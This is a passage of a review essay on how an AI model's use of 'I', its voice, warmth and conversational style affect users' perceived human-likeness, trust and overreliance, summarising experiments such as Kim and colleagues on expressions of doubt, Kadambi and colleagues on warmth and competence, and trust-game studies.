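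The pronoun changed neither anthropomorphism nor trust, but the two were strongly related. Each extra point on the anthropomorphism score, which ran from 5 to 25, was associated with about 30% higher odds of a higher trustworthiness rating.

The correlation and the experimental result are compatible because the correlation reflects differences between people, while the experiment tests differences in wording. Of two participants who both read "Here's what I found", one might like voice assistants and give the system fours on every scale, while the other might be wary of them and give it twos. Enough pairs like this would produce a strong correlation even if nobody noticed the pronoun.

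The anthropomorphism score probably accounts for part of its own link with trust, because one of its five scales runs from incompetent to competent, which overlaps with trust. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing experience to a language model, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. The anthropomorphism score adds ratings of consciousness and competence, so it can't show which is related to trust.

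The voice is a better test because it did change anthropomorphism. People who heard the answers scored the system higher on anthropomorphism than people who only read them (*d* of about 0.17). If human-likeness produced trust at the rate implied by the correlation, the voice should also have raised the odds of a higher trustworthiness rating by about 20%. With its sample size, the experiment had perhaps a two-in-three chance of detecting such a rise, but it did not detect one. This is mild evidence that much of the correlation comes from differences between people or overlap between the scales.

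The voice did raise the odds of a higher accuracy rating, by about 20%. The standard error is suspiciously small here too, but the effect would probably survive a correction. Ratings of accuracy and human-likeness rose together, but one need not have caused the other. The voice reads out the whole answer, whereas the pronoun appears once, and hearing an answer while reading it may make it easier to follow. The voice had no overall effect on perceived risk or on people's willingness to check. Cohn and colleagues advise using a voice only when the model is confident of its information. This is a sensible precaution, although they tested just one voice and did not set out to compare true answers with false ones.

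### Whether age makes a difference

An average effect of zero could hide opposite effects in different groups, for example if "I" impressed older users and irritated younger ones. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested for this with 1,530 American adults from four generations, aged 18 to 78. They varied the same two cues, the pronoun and the voice. Again, "I" had no overall effect, while speech raised anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy. Neither cue's effect differed by generation.

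Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, found the system less human-like, less trustworthy and less accurate than older people did, whichever version they saw. Baby boomers were more likely to check answers about medication and health, while Gen Z were more likely to check answers about cooking.

The 2026 paper can't safely be counted as an independent replication. It uses the same design as the 2024 paper, the teams overlap, and the size and age range of its sample mean that its participants could all come from the 2024 sample. If they do, the 2026 paper adds a finding about age but no new evidence about the pronoun.

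### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The pronoun matters more in an expression of doubt, because it identifies who is uncertain. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied such expressions in a preregistered experiment with 404 American crowd workers. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, "AI system A", and adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong, so the experiment could measure overtrust as well as trust.

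For one of these three groups, every answer opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". For the other two, a random half of the answers opened with an expression of doubt instead. One of those two groups saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The table gives averages estimated with a statistical model.

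| | Plain answers | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Participant's answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
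| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI, by 6 percentage points, and significantly raised accuracy, by 9. Impersonal doubt also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but these changes were smaller and not statistically significant.

The data don't show that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". In a direct comparison of the two kinds of doubt, agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was in the wish to use the system, which was lower with first-person doubt. The phrases also differed in more than the pronoun, since some first-person versions said "I would guess", which sounds weaker than "it seems like".

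People without AI did best, partly because the system was wrong half the time, far more often than a current assistant would be on most questions. Even so, people strongly overtrusted it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw plain answers were correct only 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

Within each group, Kim and colleagues compared the answers that expressed doubt with those that did not. The effect of doubt on individual answers differed from what the group averages showed.

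| | First-person group: no doubt → doubt | Impersonal group: no doubt → doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's answer matched the AI's | 79.5% → 73.4% | 84.7% → 70.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 92.2% → 89.2% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 43.6% → 52.0% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

Here the impersonal doubt cut agreement by 14 points, a significant drop, while the first-person doubt cut it by 6, which was not significant. The impersonal doubt also led more people to abandon the AI's answer when it was correct. The two rows on accuracy come from an exploratory analysis, so they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

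The two tables would be consistent if "I'm not sure" leads people to doubt the system in general, including the answers it gives without hesitation, while "It's not clear" leads them to doubt only the answer in front of them. Participants' own explanations fit this. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question (52% against 41%).

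Suppose the assistant told the traveller, "I'm not sure, but I'd guess the Miramar is quiet." The traveller would understand that the assistant doesn't know but that someone else, such as the hotel, might. They would then call the hotel and learn about the nightclub next door. "It's unclear whether the Miramar is quiet" could instead mean that nobody knows, in which case calling would seem less useful. The first-person doubt reduces overtrust by giving the traveller a reason to check.

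The experiment supports the checking step. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers with a first-person doubt, compared with 23% of the other answers in that group. The doubts were random and appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones, so they must have helped by making people more careful rather than by pointing to the errors. Doubts that appeared more often on wrong answers should help more.

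The groups did not differ in how human the system seemed to them or in how trustworthy they believed it was, which the study measured with statements about ability, benevolence and integrity. In this case, a sentence containing "I" made people rely on the system less without making them think worse of its motives.

How much doubt a phrase expresses probably matters more than whether it uses "I". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for both "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's", and 92% for both "I'm completely sure it's" and "With high certainty it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so a modest effect of the pronoun could have gone unnoticed, but it would be much smaller than the 88-point gap between doubt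 and confidence.

Kim and colleagues warn that the first person might strengthen confident messages as well as doubtful ones, and so increase overtrust when an assistant is confident but wrong. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* lists phrases such as "I am not entirely certain that" as a way to reduce overreliance, but tells designers to test them on their own users because such measures can backfire. A blanket ban on "I" would exclude these phrases along with "I like that idea", although an impersonal warning might have much of the same effect as the uncertainty phrases.

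### "We" instead of "I"

Changing "I" to "we" may affect how threatening AI seems. *First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) reports that "we" is associated with a stronger sense of threat from AI than "I" is, and proposes a "scope-expansion" explanation. Yin, Wakslak and Joshi studied human speech in *“I” Am More Concrete Than “We”*. Across three archives and two experiments, they found that speakers who use more concrete language also use "I" more often relative to "we", and they too connect these choices to the scope of a communication. Perhaps "we" leads people to think about AI on a larger scale, where the dangers look greater.

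This is only loosely relevant to trust in an assistant, because a person can consider AI a threat to society and still trust a particular assistant to choose a hotel. The comparison is also between two first-person pronouns, so it can't show what happens when a designer removes the first person altogether.

### Human-like words about AI

Human-like language also comes from journalists and companies, who write that AI "thinks" or "decides". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji want people to stop writing this way. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) calls this anthropomorphization by description, as opposed to anthropomorphization by design, which includes an assistant's own "I".

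In one survey, 954 people read short pitches for eight pairs of fictional products. In each pair, the pitch for one randomly chosen product used human-like language and the other did not. The human-like language presented the product as a thinker, an agent or a communicator, or described it with biological metaphors such as neurons. Participants then chose the product they would trust more for their own use, the one they thought would give users better output, or both.

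Overall, people were no more likely to choose a product when its description was human-like. The combination of product type and kind of human-like language seemed to matter more than human-like language in general. Age was the only demographic factor that correlated significantly with a preference for one style. However, the products themselves differed, and participants gave reasons for their choices such as the stakes involved and a preference for human judgement. These other influences would make a small effect of wording hard to detect.

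Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people much more to read. Their 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a seven- or eight-page packet of articles. Most packets were about either language models or recommendation systems, and the team wrote two versions of each. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them".

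The team compared changes in opinion on 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI will replace doctors and teachers. It analysed them with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and can therefore support a finding of no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of human-like wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on how competent AI would be as a teacher.

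A null result like this could mean that people don't change their minds during one session. Hou and colleagues tested this by giving 97 of the participants articles warning of catastrophic risks. These readers came away with a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So the content of articles could change opinions in one session, even though the human-like style did not. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of reading.

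Descriptions can have larger effects when they make a claim about what the AI is. Pauketat and Manoli (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 2,702 participants, in which they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling it sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and give it moral consideration, while calling it autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) likewise found that presenting large language models as companions affected the mental capacities people attributed to them. An assistant that says "I care about you" makes this kind of claim, unlike one that says "I found", so the pronoun experiments may be weak evidence about its effects.

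One result about grammar alone points the other way. Technology companies often make the AI the subject of an active verb, as when Google wrote that Gemini can "understand, explain and generate" code. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) found that such wording affected how much responsibility readers assigned to the AI and to its makers. Hou and colleagues also asked about responsibility and found no meaningful effect, but they changed many kinds of wording at once over several pages and had people rank the user, the company and the AI. None of these experiments tested "I'd go for the Miramar", but that sentence also makes the assistant the subject and leaves the company out, so the effect of grammar, if real, is relevant to the objection that "I" hides the company.

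## What voice, warmth and conversational style change

A warm tone or a spoken voice affects every sentence of an answer, while the word "I" appears only once or twice. Experiments on these stronger cues find effects more often than experiments on pronouns do. However, the cues that make an assistant seem human are often not the ones that make people trust it. Apparent competence affects trust more than warmth does, even though warmth does more to make an assistant seem human.

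### Warmth and competence

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 participants each complete 18 short interactions with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0, while hidden instructions varied its manner. For 58 participants, the instructions set the chatbot's warmth (friendliness) and competence (capability and coherence) each to a minimal, medium or maximal level. Each of these participants met all nine combinations twice.

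The other 57 participants used a chatbot that showed varying levels of two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy means working out what someone feels, and affective empathy means sharing it. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI, and they rated it on seven-point scales after every two interactions. The table shows how many points the average rating rose from the minimal to the maximal level of empathy. A dash means there was no significant effect.

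| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Competence | – | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Affective empathy | 0.5 | – | – | 0.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but it had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Kadambi and colleagues report a *d* of 0.72 for the effect of competence on trust and 0.40 for the effect of warmth on human-likeness. These values match each test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom, a calculation that gives a smaller number than the definition of *d* used earlier. By that definition, the effect of competence on trust would almost certainly be above 1, because the standard deviation of ratings on a seven-point scale rarely reaches 2.3 points.

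Trusting a coherent chatbot more than an incoherent one is reasonable, so the competence result does not by itself indicate overtrust. It would if the chatbot sounded capable while giving wrong answers, but the experiment was not designed to test that. Participants also didn't have to act on anything the chatbot told them.

Raising warmth from minimal to medium added 0.54 points to trust, which was nearly all of warmth's effect. Going from medium to maximal warmth made no significant difference. An assistant that is already friendly would therefore gain little trust by becoming friendlier, and the effect may be better described as coldness lowering trust than as warmth raising it. Participants also rated the friendlier chatbot about 0.4 points more competent, so part of warmth's small effect on trust may be trust in its competence.

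Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that friendliness without competence makes a chatbot seem less human, perhaps because it comes across as superficially agreeable. Their statistics don't support this very well. If it were true, the effect of warmth on human-likeness should have depended on competence, but the test for this was not significant (p = 0.15).

The participants came from a university subject pool and the Los Angeles area and were under 21 on average. In the generational study described earlier, young adults gave an assistant lower ratings but responded to its cues much as older people did. The sample's youth may therefore have lowered the ratings without changing the effects of the cues, although nobody has checked this for warmth. A bigger limitation may be that each participant encountered all nine combinations. Warmth is easier to notice right after talking to a cold chatbot,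 and people who use the same assistant every day don't have that comparison.

### Two kinds of empathy

Both affective and cognitive empathy made the chatbot seem more human, but only cognitive empathy detectably increased trust. If the traveller complains about a sleepless night at the last hotel, an assistant showing affective empathy might reply, "Ugh, that makes me feel awful too." One showing cognitive empathy might reply, "You sound exhausted, so quiet probably matters more than the view tonight," which, unlike the first reply, gives the traveller a reason to expect a better recommendation.

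The ratings support this explanation. Instructing the chatbot to show more cognitive empathy raised its perceived competence by 0.8 points but its perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.3. Cognitive empathy may therefore have raised trust largely by making the chatbot seem competent. If so, the empathy results repeat the main finding about warmth and competence.

This partly answers Sherry Turkle's worry about software that pretends to care. Shared feelings made participants feel slightly closer to the chatbot, as Turkle would expect, but participants didn't trust it more. However, a general trust rating doesn't measure whether they thought the chatbot meant well, the belief that concerns Turkle most.

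The topic of conversation also affected how human-like participants found the chatbot, but had no detectable effect on trust. Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to discuss biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. Among participants who talked to the warm and competent versions, those with one of the two personal topics rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 4.1 on average, compared with 3.3 for those with a factual topic. Their trust did not differ significantly, but with about 29 people in each group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

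### A conversational style and wrong answers

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested whether a conversational manner makes people trust a chatbot more when its answers are false. In the preregistered experiment, 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one question from a list and received false information from a chatbot that was either more or less conversational.

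Participants found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a report from Sundar's university. Some of the false claims were extreme, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

Liao and Sundar explain the result through what they call the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people see machines as mechanistic and unable to make subjective judgements or detect emotions. On their account, a stiff answer reminds users that they are dealing with a machine, which triggers the shortcut and makes them more doubtful. A conversational answer is less likely to trigger it. Conversational style would then work by removing a reason for doubt, without needing to give users a new reason to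 believe the answer.

This explanation resembles the CASA account of automatic social responses, but the negative machine heuristic is a belief about machines, so Liao and Sundar could ask participants about it. The data fit their explanation, although they randomly assigned only the chatbot's style, not the heuristic.

Another plausible explanation is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question, as Sundar told McVerry. A tailored answer may look more competent, which would raise credibility even among people who never thought about the limits of machines. It is also unclear why believing that machines can't detect emotions should affect whether someone believes a claim about ginger. Perhaps people think health advice requires judgement as well as facts, and so find a chatbot more convincing if it seems able to judge.

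People also hold the opposite stereotype, that machines are more objective and accurate than humans. A conversational style could weaken this belief too, which would lower trust. The net effect in this experiment was positive, but it might be negative for a task such as adding up a hotel bill, where users want a machine to be mechanical.

Because all the information was false, the experiment shows that a conversational style can increase overtrust, but not whether it makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones. If the style makes every answer more believable by the same amount, users of a mostly accurate assistant would accept more right answers and a few more wrong ones.

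Liao and Sundar also tested whether giving people a way to check the answer would lower their trust. One group got no such tool, one saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to click a verification button to continue, and one had a button they could ignore. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Those who chose to click may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the required button is the fairer test of whether checking lowers trust.

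### Voice

Voice makes an assistant seem more human, but the evidence that it raises trust is mixed. In the pronoun experiments, a voice did not detectably change overall trustworthiness. Colombatto and colleagues cite stronger results from several experiments with self-driving cars, in which people trusted a car more when it had human-like features such as a name, a gender and a voice, even though these did not affect its driving. Since such features often come together, the voice may not explain all of the increase in trust.

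What an assistant says aloud may affect trust as much as whether it has a voice. In *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, Jonas and Taddicken had German listeners rate a voice-based AI's trustworthiness moment by moment as it explained scientific topics. Jokes briefly lowered the ratings, both in the laboratory and online. Jonas and Taddicken attribute the drop to cultural expectations that science should sound objective and neutral. Empathic remarks raised the ratings, but less noticeably.

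They also found four patterns of response. Two groups of listeners were largely unaffected by humour or empathy, and the other two were sceptical of humour. A small average effect can therefore hide a strong response in some people and none in others. Humour and empathy are both human-like, so a designer who added both to make a voice "more human" might find that their effects cancelled out.

### Seeing a mind and taking its advice

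Warmth and voice may make people think that an assistant has feelings, while a capable answer makes it seem intelligent. In a preregistered study of 410 American adults, Colombatto and colleagues asked whether people who attribute feelings or intelligence to ChatGPT are more likely to take its advice. Participants rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten states related to experience, such as happiness and guilt, and ten related to intelligence, such as memory and planning. The average rating was 12 out of 100 for experience and 59 for intelligence.

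The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw an answer attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. This advice came from earlier human participants, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right only 62% of the time. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy did not improve, because the advice was no better than their own guesses.

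People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often, while those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, took it slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased, and so less reliable on factual questions. This is a reasonable guess for a quiz about populations, but people might want an adviser with feelings when the question is about a friend or a marriage.

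Participants also rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was. Those who rated it as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice in the quiz. The data fitted the hypothesis of no correlation between consciousness ratings and following advice about 50 times better than the hypothesis of a positive one.

Colombatto and colleagues did not try to change anyone's beliefs, so their results describe differences between people. Chen and colleagues tried to change beliefs by randomly assigning 470 American adults to watch either no video or a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video described tasks a model is good for, and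 the companion video described a model as a potential social partner with intentions.

People who watched the companion video rated language models as more human-like than the others did (2.6 versus 2.2 on a seven-point scale) and attributed more emotional and cognitive abilities to them. But they did not trust the models' output more. Trust was highest after the tool video, which described what the technology was useful for, at 4.8, and significantly lower after the companion video, at 4.3.

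Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the procedure with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One contradictory answer described scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal as possible, then as completely banned.

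| Video watched | Participant's answer matched Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

The companion video again increased the abilities that people attributed to language models, but which video people watched had no significant effect on overall reliance. Reliance was high in every group. When Theta was wrong, participants still gave its answer about 80% of the time.

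This null result is compatible with Colombatto and colleagues' findings. In the earlier experiment, the companion video made the models seem more intelligent, raising ratings of their cognitive abilities by about half a point, or 9% of the scale. In the population quiz, a difference of that size in attributed intelligence went with roughly 3 percentage points more advice-taking. The second experiment could easily have missed a 3-point effect, because each group's estimate was uncertain by about 5 points in either direction.

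People who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants, and they agreed with consistent answers about as often as everyone else. Explaining how a language model works may make people more alert to visible errors without making them distrust everything the model says. But the videos changed how an outside narrator described language models, not how Theta talked, so the experiment can't show what happens when an assistant presents itself as a companion.

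Experience with a model can also weaken the effect of such a description. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked through the questions with Theta attributed fewer cognitive abilities to language models than those who had not started. Theta's eight answers, several of them contradictory, offset part of the video's effect.

### Following the same users over time

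Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas people may use an assistant for years. In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) surveyed active users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked whether users saw the AI as a tool or as a social actor, whether they mainly typed or spoke to it, and how credible they found it.

At any one time, whether people saw the AI as a tool or a social actor was linked to how credible they found it. The link seemed to run through how much they enjoyed using the AI and how intelligent they thought it was, and, in the first survey, through a feeling that someone was present. Klein and Utz found no such indirect link between credibility and whether people mainly typed or spoke.

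The repeated surveys made it possible to test whether a change in how a person sees the AI leads to a later change in how credible that person finds it. Suppose Ana usually treats her assistant as a tool, but in the second survey she sees it as more of a social actor than she usually does. If this perception creates credibility, she should later find the assistant more credible than she usually does. Finding it more credible than Ben does would not be enough, because Ana may simply be more trusting than he is.

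Klein and Utz used a statistical model that separates each person's usual level from their changes over time. The results did not support the idea that when people see the AI as more social, they later find it more credible through increased presence, enjoyment or perceived intelligence. The link within each survey may therefore come from stable differences between people, such as general enthusiasm for AI. The pronoun experiments were consistent with this.

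The model could have missed a real effect. If a change in perception affects credibility for only a few hours, the effect would disappear before the next survey. And if most people's views barely change between surveys, there is little change to analyse. So the survey weakens the case that anthropomorphism causes trust, but doesn't rule it out.

### Why single studies disagree

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, generally find that human-like features are positively correlated with trust. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao) combined 62 studies of robots and software, with 18,878 participants, and found that human-like voice, personality and movement each had a moderate positive correlation with trust. *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 40 publications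 on chatbots.

These averages don't settle whether adding a human-like feature will make people trust an assistant more. Gupta and Chauhan combined correlations, which may again reflect differences between people. Combining forty publications makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this problem.

Qin, Nan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* by combining only experiments. The 25 experiments, with 4,525 participants, compared health chatbots whose conversational style was more human with ones whose style was less human. The human-like features included empathy, humour, small talk and talking about oneself. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as Cohen's *d*.

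| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Users' opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Use of the chatbot, or intention to use it | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |

The style clearly improved people's opinions of the chatbot, but any effect on use was small at most. Studies therefore disagree partly because some measure what people think and others measure what they do. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar gap between reported trust and advice-taking. However, the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and the opinion ratings cover whether people liked the chatbot and found it helpful, as well as whether they trusted it.

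Studies also disagree because they compare human-like assistants with different alternatives. In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth raised trust mainly because the alternative was a chatbot instructed to show as little warmth as possible. If they had compared only medium and maximal warmth, they would have reported no effect on trust.

Adding a human-like cue may also change other things about an assistant. A conversational answer, for example, may be more tailored to the question. Training a model to be warm, instead of instructing it to be, may also change the accuracy of its answers. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders, including decency, vibrancy and subservience, while discussing matters such as stress at work. The participants found it more human-like and reported greater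 trust. But they had chosen its personality themselves, and people may trust a chatbot more because they control it or because it behaves as they like.

The participants also differ. Gupta and Chauhan found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualist ones. Experiments in ten countries, which the next section covers, showed that a design choice that works in one country can have the opposite effect in another. The results from the American students who talked to Gemini and the Germans who disliked jokes about science therefore may not apply to users elsewhere.

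Zhou and colleagues found that a human-like voice was more strongly related to trust in organizational settings, while appearance and personality were more strongly related to it in other settings. Appearance and personality also mattered more when the agent was a servant than when it was a collaborator. Most consumer assistants take orders from the user, so studies of robots as coworkers may underestimate how much an assistant's personality affects trust.

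Finally, the length of the relationship may matter. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) combined 165 studies of whether customers felt that someone was present when they dealt with an artificial agent. This feeling was linked to greater satisfaction and loyalty, but the link was weaker in emotional or long-term encounters, the ones that worry critics most. This loyalty is to the company, however, and customers who keep coming back may like the service without believing that the assistant puts their interests first.

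## Whether a humanlike assistant seems more cooperative

Someone who finds an assistant warm and easy to talk to may also feel that it is working with them toward a shared goal. Researchers can ask about that feeling in a questionnaire, but participants risk no money by calling an assistant cooperative, whereas in a money game they lose money if they trust a selfish partner. In an experiment that used such a game in six countries, people entrusted no more money to a chatbot that seemed more human. In other games, people's willingness to cooperate depended on how their partner behaved and on whether they knew it was a machine.

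### How money games measure trust

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game in which each participant received 100 points, worth 2.5 US cents each, and played with an AI partner. The participant chose how many points to send to the AI. The experimenters tripled those points, and the AI could return any number of them.

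Suppose Ana sends 60 points and keeps 40. The AI receives 180. If it returns half of them, Ana ends with 40 + 90 = 130 points, or $3.25. If it returns nothing, she ends with 40 points, or $1.00. She could have kept $2.50 by sending nothing. In general:

final points = 100 − points sent + points returned

Ana therefore gains from sending points only if the AI returns more than a third of what it receives. The more she sends, the more she can lose if it returns less.

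Senders typically trust another person with about half of their money, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). In a one-round game, a sender who expected the partner to care only about its own points would send nothing, because such a partner would return nothing.

The other common game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

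A player who is sure that the partner will cooperate can cooperate too or defect and take the $5, so someone who defects against an AI may be sure that it will cooperate. Choices in this game therefore depend on how people are willing to treat a partner as well as on what they expect from it. A sender in the trust game has no such temptation, so the number of points sent measures the sender's expectations more directly, although it also depends on how willing the sender is to take risks.

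### Two experiments from 1996

If people treat computers as social actors, they might also accept one as a teammate. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tested this with 56 students in a task that involved no money. The students ranked 12 items by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert, exchanged views on each item with a computer, and then ranked the items again. The computer's ranking was derived from the student's own by a fixed rule, so that every student met the same amount of disagreement. For example, if a student ranked an item second, the computer ranked it fifth.

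The researchers told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that they were working as individuals. They also told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count. Every student received the same fairly impersonal messages from the computer, such as a statement that the flashlight was the only reliable way to signal after dark.

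The team label had no detectable effect. The shared evaluation made students feel more like part of a team, see themselves as more cooperative, and find the computer's information better and friendlier. They also moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The published statistics convert to a *d* of about 1.4 for how cooperative the students felt, and about 0.9 each for feeling part of a team and for the change in rankings.

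Nass and colleagues argued that the small sample did not explain the label's failure to show an effect, because the test statistics were so low. However, a comparison of 28 students with 28 others can't rule out a medium-sized effect. The large effects also warrant some caution, since Heyselaar could not reproduce the politeness result from the same research programme.

If the effect of the shared evaluation is real, it has little to do with the computer seeming human. The students felt they were cooperating because they believed they would succeed or fail together with the computer, which is a sensible reason. But a shared grade does not make advice better, and the computer's ranking was only a reshuffled copy of the student's own, so the extra agreement with it looks like overtrust.

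Nass and colleagues suggested that designers could produce the same team effects by making users more aware that they depend on the computer, without changing the interaction. For example, a travel company's assistant could write "We're in this together" while recommending a sponsor's hotel. The traveller might feel that they and the assistant had a common interest, even if the company earned more when the traveller chose badly.

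In a prisoner's dilemma experiment published in 1996, Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters had participants play several rounds with a person, a text-only computer or a more humanlike computer. In some rounds, the partners could discuss what to do and make promises before choosing.

After a discussion in the first round, most participants proposed cooperating. They kept their promises to the text-only computer as often as to a person, but kept fewer to the more humanlike computer. Cooperation fell sharply when a partner of any kind avoided discussion. So discussion increased cooperation, while making the computer more humanlike, if anything, reduced it. The humanlike computers of 1996 were crude, and today's might not put people off as much. Nass and Brave later found that "I" worked badly in a synthesized voice, which suggests a similar problem with machines that are only partly convincing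 as humans.

### What people notice in a humanlike chatbot

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first studied what users pay attention to in a chatbot, before changing how human it seemed. In this first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages for four or five minutes, mostly about food and cooking. The model's instructions prevented it from claiming to be human or to have a body or emotions.

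About 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious. When asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, participants gave much more practical answers.

| What participants mentioned | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | 24.4% |
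| Response speed | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, intentions or a soul | Under 0.5% each |

The figures combine praise and complaints, so a person who found the chatbot suspiciously fast counts toward response speed. They are also rough, because a language model sorted the answers into 38 categories and two human coders who checked a sample often disagreed with each other. But coding errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 32% and almost nothing.

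The contrast with the 75% who rated the chatbot as conscious is a reason to be cautious about rating scales. People may tick "somewhat conscious" because a question raises the idea, even though it played no part in their impression of the conversation. Critics such as Turkle worry most about chatbots that seem to feel or care, but these users noticed whether a chatbot did its part in the conversation, which a rule against "I" would not change.

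Ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness also differed by country, averaging 4.0 out of 5 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.3 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues chose these two groups after looking at the data. Part of the gap may exist because respondents in some countries choose high numbers more readily, whatever the question.

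### More human, but no more trusted

The second study tested whether making the chatbot more humanlike would change how people treated it. The researchers recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They told everyone that the partner was a language model and randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of GPT-4o that differed in two ways.

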